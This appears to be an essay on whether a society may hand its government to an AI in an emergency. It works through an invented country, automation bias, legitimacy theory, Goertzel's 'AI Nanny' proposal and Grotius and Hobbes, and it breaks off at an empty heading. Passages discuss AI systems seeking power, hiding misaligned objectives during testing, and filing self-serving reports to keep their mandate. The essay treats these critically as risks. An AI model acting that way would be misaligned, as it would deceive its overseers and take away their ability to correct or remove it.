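# Handing the government of a society to an AI system in a crisis: legitimacy, consent and reversibility

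## What it means to hand government to an AI

Handing the government of a society to an AI system means giving it binding power over collective decisions, such as which towns have electricity, which roads stay open and how much grain leaves the warehouses. Asking the system for advice on these decisions is a much smaller step. The idea comes up mostly in emergencies, when ministers and parliaments seem too slow or too divided to respond, and it raises old questions in political philosophy about who may rule and who can give them that authority.

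No society has handed its government to an AI system. The nearest approaches are Albania's AI "minister", Diella, and the "AI Nanny", a guardian system that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed but nobody has built. Diella has the title, but its work on public tenders was still "in development" a year after its appointment, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

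### An invented case

A hypothetical country of ten million people has a failing power grid and food supply. Its parliament is considering a bill that would give one AI system binding control of electricity, fuel, food and movement for 180 days, with an option to renew. The system's mandate consists of those powers and their scope, conditions and duration.

A mandate over four domains is broader than it may sound. Whoever controls food, fuel and movement also decides, in effect, who gets to work, which hospital runs its generators and whether a remote village can stay where it is through the winter. This outline of the bill leaves open who, if anyone, could overrule a single order during the 180 days. The answer determines what kind of authority parliament would be creating.

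### Adviser, delegate, ruler

As an adviser, the system might forecast that the grid will collapse on Thursday unless three towns lose power on Wednesday. A minister then decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* calls an expert whose advice the layman is free to take or leave a "theoretical authority", whereas a political authority imposes duties. Kazakhstan's parliament uses AI as an adviser. Its AI-Quryltai platform, which draws on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts, helped deputies draft a bill on children's safety online, with more than 120 amendments. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* reports that qualified specialists still make the final professional assessment.

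As a delegate, the system would order the three towns off the grid, and their power would be cut without anyone signing the order. The order would be binding, but a minister, a court or parliament could cancel it. States already delegate in this way to human bodies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, which governs public agencies, because these agencies pose a similar problem: they know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. Administrative law sets rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may hand over and which procedures keep the agency in line. It is less clear whether those procedures would work on software. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats the government as a principal and the AI system as its agent, and notes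 that even technically trained administrators find such systems hard to audit, which makes monitoring difficult and expensive.

As a ruler, the system would issue the same order, and nobody could cancel it during the mandate. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good, with no duty to follow what citizens prefer. A ruler need not be so independent, because the role depends on who can overrule the system, however it reaches its decisions. Lechterman also discusses "data democracy", Jamie Susskind's idea of supplementing or replacing votes with a running analysis of the data people generate in daily life. A system that followed those data exactly would still be a ruler if no human body could reverse its decisions.

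### How an adviser turns into a ruler

Suppose the invented parliament chooses the cautious version of the bill, in which the system proposes orders and a committee of five officials must sign each one before it takes effect. In the first week the committee reads closely and changes a few orders. Each change takes an hour, and two of them turn out badly. By the third week several hundred proposals arrive every day and the committee signs them all. To save time, parliament drops the signature requirement, so orders now take effect at once unless the committee objects within the hour. In law, this changes the system from an adviser to a delegate, but in practice nothing changes because the committee was already approving every order. Then the committee stops objecting, and the system becomes a ruler in practice, though not in law.

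Research on how people work with automated systems makes this story plausible. The habit behind it is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Officials may do this partly because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that following the computer's advice also lets them reduce their own responsibility. Under heavy workloads, even the strictest arrangement, in which a person approves every decision, becomes rubber-stamping, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not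 make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity because participants anchored on it.

People may make more mistakes in overseeing an AI system when it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A flawless first month could therefore lead the invented committee to check the system less in the fifth.

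Deference can wear off, however. Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, also cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that the judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. But the judges could return to their own long practice, which a committee facing several hundred novel orders a day does not have. Known remedies include making officials record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of approvals. All of these take time, which the country in the example is short of. The European Union's AI Act requires less. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness would not give officials the time to review several hundred orders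 in a day.

Most of these findings concern single cases, such as one defendant or one patient, so they are only indirect evidence of how a cabinet would behave. They also focus on the official. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight should also protect the person affected by the decision, who needs room to understand, question and reshape it. In the example, ten million people would be affected, and few of them will ever meet the committee.

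The mandate can also grow. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) describes a sequence that starts with a system doing assigned tasks better than people can. People are then strongly tempted to let it choose the tasks, and after that to let it set priorities. If threats arrive faster than people can process them, they may give it blanket authority to decide and act. In the invented country, a system assigned to distribute the available fuel could end up deciding whether hospitals or harvests matter more. This sequence is a forecast, unsupported by measurements. But Lazar and Pascal also point out that a system is not under control if people will predictably fail to use the controls, and that holds whether or not the forecast is right.

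### The terms

Eight words carry most of the argument about the bill. The examples all come from the invented country.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | The right to rule | Whoever set the fuel ration had the right to set it. |
| Public acceptance | The fact that people approve of a government or put up with it | Most drivers tell a pollster that the ration is fine. |
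| Consent | Voluntary and informed agreement to a power by those who will live under it | Voters understand the bill, have a workable alternative and vote yes. |
| Delegation | Lending a power that the giver can still supervise and withdraw | Parliament lends the system control of fuel and reviews its orders every week. |
| Alienation | Giving a power away for good, with no right to take it back | Parliament gives up control of fuel on behalf of every later parliament. |
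| Revocation | The formal act of withdrawing a mandate | On day 90 parliament votes to end the system's powers. |
| Reversibility | The practical ability to resume human government after revocation | On day 91 human engineers can still run the grid. |
| Accountability | A relation in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences | A district goes hungry, and a named official must explain why to a committee that can dismiss her. |

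The legal right to revoke an AI system's mandate does not guarantee that the handover can be reversed in practice. A parliament may still have that right after the last people who could run the power grid without the system have left.

### Legitimacy and public acceptance

Legitimacy has two meanings in the scholarly literature. *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants have faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legal rules. Most philosophers use the word to mean an actual right to rule, which a regime cannot gain just because people have faith in it. In the table, Weber's sense falls under public acceptance.

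Thomas Hobbes held that any power able to keep order and protect its subjects deserved their obedience. On that view, an AI system that kept people supplied with electricity and food would need no further claim to rule. Most later writers disagree, and one practical reason is that people can trust an institution that doesn't deserve it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, note that Volkswagen and Enron had excellent reputations until their misconduct came out. They think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems because people stop re-examining an institution they deal with every day, software looks objective, and its owners often keep its workings secret.

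Surveys measure acceptance, and their results depend on the question asked. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues asked people how they would most like their community to handle its decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, while 49.7% wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. In the same round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, so many participants evidently thought both that an AI might decide better and that it should not decide. The 1,103 participants were mostly under 35 and do not represent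 any country. In a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants likewise found AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. These findings describe attitudes and do not authorise anyone to ration food, just as 90% approval would not make a popular general president.

### Accuracy and fairness

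Stone and Mittelstadt borrow from the philosopher Seth Lazar a distinction between three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how the holders use power, and expertise bears on both how they use it and what for, but none of these qualities determines who should hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is hopeless with money. Even if you are an excellent investor who cares about the friend and would manage the accounts scrupulously, you have no right to take them over.

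Suppose two copies of one AI system would issue identical rations. Parliament switches on the first after a debate and a vote, while the company that owns the data centre switches on the second on its own initiative. If only the first has any claim to obedience, something other than the accuracy and fairness of the rations must explain the difference.

An AI system needs more than accurate knowledge of people's wishes to govern legitimately. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers an AI that measures the popular will in finer detail than any election could, and compares it to Multivac, the all-knowing computer in Isaac Asimov's stories. The paper rejects such a system as a substitute for voting, partly because political legitimacy rests on informed consent and an AI process of this kind could not provide the necessary guarantees.

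Good results do matter. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, an illegitimate regime that was still justified in enforcing its law against murder. By the same reasoning, people in the invented country might do well to follow an order that keeps a hospital lit, even if the system had no right to give it. Some philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, go further and hold that an authority can gain legitimacy by helping people do what they already have reason to do. On that view, accuracy would matter far more than the example of the friend allows. But the theory is contested, and without such a theory a record of good forecasts does not establish that the system has a right to govern.

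### What parliament would have to settle

The bill raises seven questions. The order matters somewhat, since a "no" to an early one can make the rest idle.

1. Need: is the emergency grave enough, and the system good enough, to justify setting ordinary government aside?
2. Consent: can a people give away its right to govern itself, and does a vote count as agreement when food is running out?
3. Right to rule: would better decisions entitle the system to make them, and can citizens be free under orders that they cannot follow or contest?
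4. Law: does the constitution allow parliament to transfer public power to a machine?
5. Accountability: who answers for it if a ration order leaves a district hungry?
6. Expiry: what would make day 180 the last day, when parliament can renew the mandate?
7. Recovery: once the mandate ends, could people actually run the country's grid and food supply again?

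## The argument that a crisis justifies the handover

The case for the invented country's bill is an argument from necessity. It has four premises:

1. The danger is grave.
2. Human institutions are too slow or too divided to avert it.
3. The AI system would do better.
4. No milder measure would be enough.

The four premises are mainly factual, and supporters of the bill would have to establish them for this country and this emergency. Even if all four are true, concluding that parliament may pass the bill also requires the principle that people may set ordinary government aside when nothing else will keep them safe. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, defends such a principle for human governments.

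### What supporters would have to show

To support the first premise, they need an estimate of how likely the collapse is within the 180 days, how many people it would harm and whether the country could recover. A week of blackouts and a winter without food are both emergencies, but only the second comes close to justifying a transfer of power over food and movement. The source of the estimate also matters, because the company that built the system would gain from an alarming one.

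The second premise is about this particular parliament. Legislatures are often slow, but many can give ministers emergency powers, so the AI system should be compared with a government that uses those powers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests the problem could get worse, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, so that governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. These are reasons to worry about human government as it stands, but they don't show that an AI system would govern better.

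A parliament too divided to ration fuel would have to agree, in time, to hand over control of electricity, fuel, food and movement all at once. If it can do that, perhaps it could pass a rationing law instead. Supporters can reply that parties that would fight over every ration may still agree on an arbiter, as neighbours in a boundary dispute may agree on a surveyor. But this works only if the parties agree on what the arbiter should aim for. If they disagree about whether hospitals or harvests come first, they will have the same quarrel as soon as someone has to write the system's goals.

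To establish the third premise, supporters must show that the system would govern better, not just that it forecasts accurately. Forecasting the demand for electricity, for example, is a small part of deciding who goes without it. Supporters should also account for the chance that the system does something parliament never intended. National emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so the system would have little or no record of handling them. Parliament could run it alongside the ministry for a month and compare its proposed orders with the ministers' real ones. That trial would show how the system behaves as a supervised adviser, but it might behave differently once it governed.

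The fourth premise fails if anything short of a handover would keep people alive. Parliament could use the same system as an adviser, lend it control of electricity alone, appoint a human emergency cabinet or borrow engineers and grain from a neighbouring country. Supporters have to show that all of these would fail to keep people alive, not just that a handover would do slightly better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets a similar standard for any AI authority: lower levels of government must have shown that they cannot do the job, the system's powers must be in proportion to that failure, and something must effectively stop those powers from growing. The last condition is difficult because, as Rost points out, there will always be a case for giving another task to a system that outperforms every human institution at every task.

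### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) applies the argument from necessity to the whole planet. Goertzel worries about a badly managed Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people advance technology beyond what people can predict. He proposes delaying the Singularity with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across many fields as a person can. The AGI would keep the world under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to bring it about safely.

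The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes, though Goertzel describes this as only "somewhat above the human level". It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and other buildings. Its designers would give it a fixed set of goals:

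- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods such as food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
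- a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

Goertzel's argument has five premises. Nobody can feasibly halt the exponential advance of technology. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. People also become less able to monitor what others are developing and to prevent disasters. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel calls this last premise a value judgment and regards the other four as likely but uncertain.

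His five premises do not include the claim that the Nanny would govern well once built, a gap that the argument for the bill does not have. He addresses this only in his replies to critics, where he says the test is whether the Nanny would be better than the alternatives.

The rule about majorities is the only goal that gives the public any influence, and it is much weaker than a vote. The Nanny itself would estimate what people would oppose, without having to ask them. It could go ahead with a measure that half the world opposed, because half is not a strong majority. The rule is also only an inhibition, so a stronger goal may override it. Even if most people wanted the Nanny to step down, no goal on the list would explicitly require it to.

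Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. Under his design, the Nanny's mandate has an end date, but people would not get control back, because the Nanny would pass it to a more intelligent AI. For humanity, the handover is therefore an alienation of power. Goertzel says he doesn't know what would happen after the 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved, one option would be to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. In his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a Nanny designed to forestall the Singularity "eternally", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier premise that permanent restraint is undesirable.

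### Could anyone control the Nanny?

Muehlhauser and Salamon raised the main technical objection in 2012. According to Turchin in *Narrow AI Nanny*, they argued that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to postpone. Before people could safely put such a machine in charge of the world, they would need to know how to give something more intelligent than themselves the goals they intended, and how to make sure it kept those goals. If they already knew how to do this, they would have less need of a Nanny.

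Goertzel had already answered a version of this objection. He thinks the hardest task is preserving the goals of a machine that keeps redesigning itself, and that the Nanny would avoid this task because its designers would have forbidden radical redesign. He also denies that power would corrupt the Nanny, because he regards corruption by power as a feature of human psychology. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this holds for systems competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors.

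These replies are reasonable, but they mostly concern goals that change, and the Nanny's goals might be wrong from the start. Goertzel admits that this is a hard problem without a perfect solution. He relies on the Nanny's duty to listen to suggestions, but concedes that it might misunderstand that duty too. In that case, its inhibition against changing its goals would preserve the mistake. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo.

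Later research makes the replies less convincing. Rost cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies tend to involve gaining and keeping power. The proof does not depend on evolution or on competition between equals. Rost also cites Hubinger and colleagues, who describe how a trained model could develop a different objective from the one its designers trained it to pursue, yet appear to behave well in tests. Goertzel had in mind a machine with an explicit list of goals, and he accepted that the job might be harder if designers poorly understood how their system worked. Designers of large models are in roughly that position, since, according to Rost, current inspection methods can identify individual features but cannot explain decisions.

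Turchin responds to the control problem by proposing narrow AI, less capable software that is good at limited tasks such as finding patterns in surveillance data. A powerful state would use it as a worldwide "AI Police" to detect and stop dangerous AI research. People would still direct the software, so this would not strictly be a handover to an AI system, and the problem would become how to control the state that owned it. Turchin warns that a state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and that one that succeeded could become a corrupt, totalitarian world government. He writes that the plan is "not what we recommend" and would prefer countries to form a United Nations committee on global risks. But he thinks the committee would also need an AI Police, and that this kind of approach might be the only way to stop a hostile superintelligence.

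### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, develops the idea behind Goertzel's second and third premises. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them at home from common materials, because among billions of people a few would have used them. Without claiming that the urn contains a black ball, Bostrom argues that if it does, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it develops far stronger preventive policing and global governance than it has now.

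Many people who worry about destructive technology propose no such remedy. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks the central problem of the century is how civilisation develops alongside technologies that give people ever more power to improve the world and to damage it. Bostrom's argument goes further, but it only partly supports a handover. It concerns how grave the danger is and how weak present institutions are. Human agencies could, at least in principle, run the surveillance he describes, so the argument doesn't show that an AI system should rule.

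Goertzel challenges his critics to name a realistic alternative that is less odious. Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) offers one in *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes that people build other kinds of AI instead of AGI or superintelligence. For risks that come from AI itself, this would be milder than putting an AI in charge of the world. Goertzel had rejected this kind of restraint because he thought that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity.

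But the Nanny has a similar problem. Goertzel accepts that either someone would have to install it by force, "without asking everybody else's permission", or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the danger. Leaders who could cooperate that closely might also be able to agree not to build the dangerous technology. A defender of the Nanny can reply that people would secretly break such an agreement and human inspectors would not catch them. The disagreement is then about whether inspection could work, a much narrower question than whether humanity needs a ruler.

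### Who decides that there is a crisis?

All of these arguments depend on someone judging that there is an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the situation in which normal rules no longer apply. He believed that liberal democracies had no one able to make this decision. Mittiga replies that virtually every government has some provision for emergency rule, although many define only vaguely what may trigger it and how far it extends.

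Vague rules invite abuse. Mittiga's example is Chile in October 2019, when the government sent militarised police against students protesting over a rise in metro fares. The police violence set off much larger protests, some of them destructive, and the government declared martial law in the name of security. Mittiga rejects this justification because the government had created the threat and could have calmed the situation by other means. A critique published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues more generally that a state that justifies its existence by fighting existential threats may become an existential threat.

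A handover makes the decision harder to check. Suppose that on day 170 the AI system reports that the invented country's grid is still too fragile for people to run. The report is based on the system's own sensors and models, and the system's powers depend on it. It may be honest, but ministers couldn't tell it from a mistaken or self-serving report without their own engineers and meters. A parliament that wanted to make this judgment itself would therefore have to keep paying for both throughout the mandate.

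*Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) describes a problem that even independent meters would not solve. Older theories of crisis government assume that a threat is already present, and they justify breaking the normal rules by the approval people give afterwards, once they have seen the danger and the rescue. A government that acts on a forecast can't count on this approval, because if it succeeds, the disaster never happens and nobody sees the emergency that was supposed to justify its powers. Slate draws on the Talmud's discussion of preventing a civilisation-scale catastrophe to develop a theory of when governments may act on foresight.

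A period without collapse is weak evidence that the system helped. Suppose the invented country's supply had a 20% chance of collapsing under human government, and the system may or may not have cut that to 5%. A period without collapse had a 95% chance of occurring if the system helped and an 80% chance if it made no difference. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the system helped should end up about 54% confident that it did. Parliament could learn more by requiring the system to publish its forecasts in advance, or by leaving one comparable district under human management. The second method would deny that district protection it might need, which is hard to defend if the emergency is real.

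### Can safety justify authoritarian power?

Mittiga supplies the moral principle the argument needs. He divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its people safe, which includes securing food, water and shelter and preventing avoidable catastrophes. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways its people find acceptable. Today that usually means democracy and individual rights, while in earlier periods it could mean having rulers of the right religion or ancestry.

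In normal times a government can keep people safe while respecting democracy and rights. When these conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because people must survive before they can live well, and democracy and rights cannot last long amid extreme scarcity. He observes that democracies already act on this principle. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, and during the COVID-19 pandemic liberal states restricted movement and postponed elections. Mittiga concludes that a grave enough climate emergency could justify measures such as limits on meat or censorship of climate denial, even against the wishes of voters.

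Mittiga argues that authoritarian power should meet three conditions. It should be necessary, meaning that no other option would work at the speed or scale required, it should have a reasonable chance of success, and it should go only as far as the crisis demands. He also denies that a fully authoritarian government can become legitimate through good climate policy alone while democratic institutions could still survive in some areas of life. He presents the argument as a warning that people who want to avoid justifying such powers should prevent such emergencies. According to a review by Brinkmann (2025), he develops this theme in his 2024 book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*. He argues there that anyone who cares about justice or the rule of law should try to avoid losing the conditions that make justice and political stability possible.

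Mittiga's argument concerns human governments, and the closest he comes to a handover is suggesting that future standards of legitimacy might favour a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" with the power to strike down laws. Still, his principle applies quite well to a crisis handover, since food and electricity are basic matters of safety. Opponents can also use it, because in his account a government must remain able to protect people in the future, including from threats that nobody has yet identified. An irreversible handover would leave the country defenceless against failures of the AI system, so it could fail a test based on safety alone.

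Several critics dispute the facts behind the argument. Mittiga observes that nearly all wealthy democracies have responded inadequately to climate change, but he leaves open whether authoritarian governments do better overall. Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), argue that democracies perform better and benefit from being flexible and accountable. Hafner-Burton and colleagues, in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), agree that authoritarianism is no answer but don't think the type of regime is the main constraint. They argue that results vary widely and that fossil fuel interests can capture both democracies and autocracies. A response published by ZNetwork, *eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, blames the West's failures on too little democracy and proposes more of it.

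If any of these critics is right, a poor record on climate policy is weak evidence that democracy itself is the obstacle. Supporters of the handover could not then conclude that parliaments in general fail just because their own has. The comparison also covers only human governments, so it offers no evidence either way about how an AI system would do.

The choice between democracy as it is and authoritarian rule may also be a false one. Ellis makes this objection to Nomi Lazar and Wallace in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy* (2025), and rejects their view of climate change as an urgent but essentially ordinary policy problem. The invented parliament could similarly reform how it handles emergencies without carrying on as before or giving up control. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Nomi Lazar and Wallace insist that they take the climate threat seriously and that the authoritarian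 position they attack is not a straw man.

In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, a reply to these critics in the same symposium, Mittiga (2025) takes the central question to be whether states could ever be justified in using authoritarian emergency powers against climate change, and describes their answer as a firm no. To refute that absolute ban, Mittiga needs only one conceivable emergency in which such powers would be right, whereas supporters of the bill have to show that this emergency is such a case.

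The essay *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency* criticizes the priority given to safety, arguing that "ensuring survival" cannot be the foundation of legitimacy, even in an argument confined to the climate crisis. A defender of Mittiga can accept that survival isn't the whole basis of legitimacy and still say that it comes first when people are about to starve. This weaker claim seems hard to deny, but it justifies only the measures needed to feed them.

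*Democracy and Climate Action*, a set of comments on Mittiga's article, asks whether he is defending authoritarian regimes or authoritarian policies that a democracy adopts. The comments report that he settled on policies. An elected government that imposes a harsh fuel ration is adopting a policy, and it remains in place to answer for the ration and repeal it. Handing the choice of rations to an AI system changes who governs. Mittiga's argument could therefore justify very strict rationing in the invented country without justifying the bill.

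### The argument in numbers

Some invented numbers show how the premises interact. Suppose the disaster would cause 100 units of harm, and has a 20% chance of happening under human government and a 5% chance under the AI system. There is also a 10% chance that the system betrays its mandate by using its powers for something parliament never authorised. If people can soon take control back, a betrayal causes 10 units of harm. If they can't, it causes *L* units, a value left open because nobody knows how bad permanent misrule would be. The expected loss is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

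| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No handover | 0.20 × 100 | 20 |
| Reversible handover | (0.05 × 100) + (0.10 × 10) | 6 |
| Irreversible handover | (0.05 × 100) + (0.10 × *L*) | 5 + 0.1*L* |

The reversible handover easily beats human government. The irreversible one beats it only if 5 + 0.1*L* is less than 20, which means *L* must be below 150, or permanent misrule must be less than one and a half times as bad as the disaster. The reversible handover is also better than the irreversible one whenever *L* is above 10, so on these figures parliament should consider an irreversible handover only if it cannot have a reversible one.

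This result depends heavily on how likely the disaster is without the system. If the chance under human government is 10% instead of 20%, the expected loss from keeping human government is 10. The reversible handover is still better, with an expected loss of 6, but the irreversible one is now better than human government only if *L* is below 50. If the chance is 6%, even the reversible handover is no better than keeping human government. People who want emergency powers have an obvious reason to overstate this chance.

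The table also presents reversibility as a known fact, but parliament would have only an estimate. Suppose that *L* is 1,000 and that *r* is the chance that people try to take control back and fail. The expected loss from the supposedly reversible handover is then 6 + 99*r*, which is lower than that of human government only if *r* is below about 14%. A milder measure would be to use the same system only as an adviser, with no power to betray anyone. If that cut the risk of disaster to 8%, the expected loss would be 8, which is lower than that of the handover if *r* is above about 2%. A small doubt about getting control back can therefore defeat the fourth premise, even when the system is better at preventing the disaster as a ruler than as an adviser.

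Supporters can reasonably reply that the disaster may be irreversible too. A cost of 100 suits a grid failure from which the country recovers, but it makes little sense for extinction or the permanent collapse of society. Suppose the disaster and permanent misrule both have the same cost, *L*. Human government then has an expected loss of 0.20*L* and the irreversible handover one of 0.15*L*, so the handover is better however large *L* is. This helps explain why Goertzel's argument about the fate of humanity can seem to justify so much more than an argument about a failing grid. But the result now depends entirely on the probabilities. If the chance of betrayal were 16% instead of 10%, the handover would be worse than human government, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance to within six percentage points.

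The sum adds the two risks as though they were separate, although a system that violated its mandate might cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. It also leaves out how the losses are distributed. An order that cuts off a remote village to save fuel for three cities may reduce the total loss but leave the villagers to bear all of it. Finally, the sum counts no harm from a handover if the system averts the disaster and keeps to its mandate, even though ten million people would have spent 180 days under a government they could not overrule.

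## Whether a people can give away its right to govern itself

Even if supporters of the bill establish all four of their premises, so that the handover would save lives and nothing milder would, it doesn't follow that anyone in the invented country has the right to hand over its government. A starving man may have an excellent reason to sell his neighbour's house, but he has no right to, because it isn't his. Philosophers argued from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth about whether a people can give away its right to govern itself, though they mostly had kings in mind.

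Their arguments apply differently to two versions of the bill. The revocable version is a delegation, in which parliament can cancel any of the AI system's orders and end its mandate on any day. The permanent version is an alienation, because parliament gives up control of electricity, fuel, food and movement for good.

### The case for a right to surrender

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues in *The Division of War Into Public and Private*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), that a people can give away its right to govern itself and keep no part of it. Jewish and Roman law both allowed a person to enter the service of any master he pleased, and Grotius sees no reason why a whole people could not do the same. He accepts that the results may be bad, but answers that every form of government has its dangers. He also thinks that a people, like a person, is free to choose a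 worse way of life over a better one.

The reasons he gives for surrender fit the invented country well. A people may have no other way to escape destruction or, in a famine, to find food. He cites the Campanians, who in desperation gave Rome their city, lands and temples. He also denies that whoever creates a power always keeps control of it. When the soldiers who had elected Valentinian emperor made a demand he disliked, Valentinian replied that electing him had been their choice, but granting the request was now his. An AI system with a permanent mandate could refuse parliament's requests on the same grounds.

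Grotius could also accept the revocable version, because parliament could annul every order, and he calls a power sovereign only if no other human will can annul its acts. But he insists that a Roman dictator was sovereign during his term, because being temporary doesn't change the nature of a right. If nobody could overrule the system for 180 days, it would be sovereign for that time rather than a delegate, even though its power had an end date.

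The argument is weakest where it moves from what a person may do to what a people may do. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up only his own freedom, whereas a parliament that surrenders a country's right to govern itself also gives up that right for everyone who opposed the decision. Grotius also took his premise, that a person may sell himself, from legal systems that accepted slavery, and few readers would now accept it.

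Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), tries to make every subject a party to the surrender. He distinguishes an "actor", who speaks or acts for someone else, from the "author", who owns what the actor does, much as a client owns a contract that her lawyer signs for her. A crowd becomes a people when its members promise one another to treat the acts of a single representative as their own. The majority chooses this representative, and those who voted against the choice must accept it because they tacitly agreed to do so when they joined the assembly. Anyone who never joined must also submit or remain in a state of war, in which others may kill him without injustice, and this looks more like a threat than an agreement.

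The subjects make the promise only to one another. The sovereign promises nothing, so it cannot break the agreement, and a subject who complains about a ration is complaining about his own act. Hobbes's reason for this is practical. If a ruler held power on conditions, someone would have to judge whether he had met them, and without an accepted judge the dispute would return to violence. Suppose the permanent bill says the system forfeits its powers if it lets a district starve. If the system decides whether that has happened, the clause is worthless. If a court decides and can enforce its decision, the court has final authority and the system isn't sovereign.

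For Hobbes, a revocable grant of power is ordinary administration. A king whose power others can limit is only their minister, and so is a king elected for a term, if someone else has the right to choose what follows. If nobody has that right, the elected king was an absolute sovereign from the start and must name his own successor. A bill that handed over government for 180 days without settling who governs on day 181 could therefore accidentally create a sovereign. Hobbes also warns that assemblies in great danger appoint dictators, and that these "temporary monarchs" have robbed assemblies of their power more often than regents have robbed child kings of theirs.

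He also permits a permanent handover, but parliament would have to give the system everything to make it sovereign. A sovereign can give away lesser powers, such as coining money, and still protect its subjects. The essential powers, which include the army, the courts and taxation, belong together, and a grant of any of them is void unless the giver plainly renounces sovereignty itself. If parliament gave away control of food and movement for ever but kept the army and the courts, it would still rule if those were lesser powers, and the grant would be void if they were essential.

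Even then, Hobbes holds that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and that a person may disobey an order to go without food. The remote village that loses its supplies under a ration order could ignore the order, but would have no right to depose the system that issued it.

### Why the power may not be theirs to give

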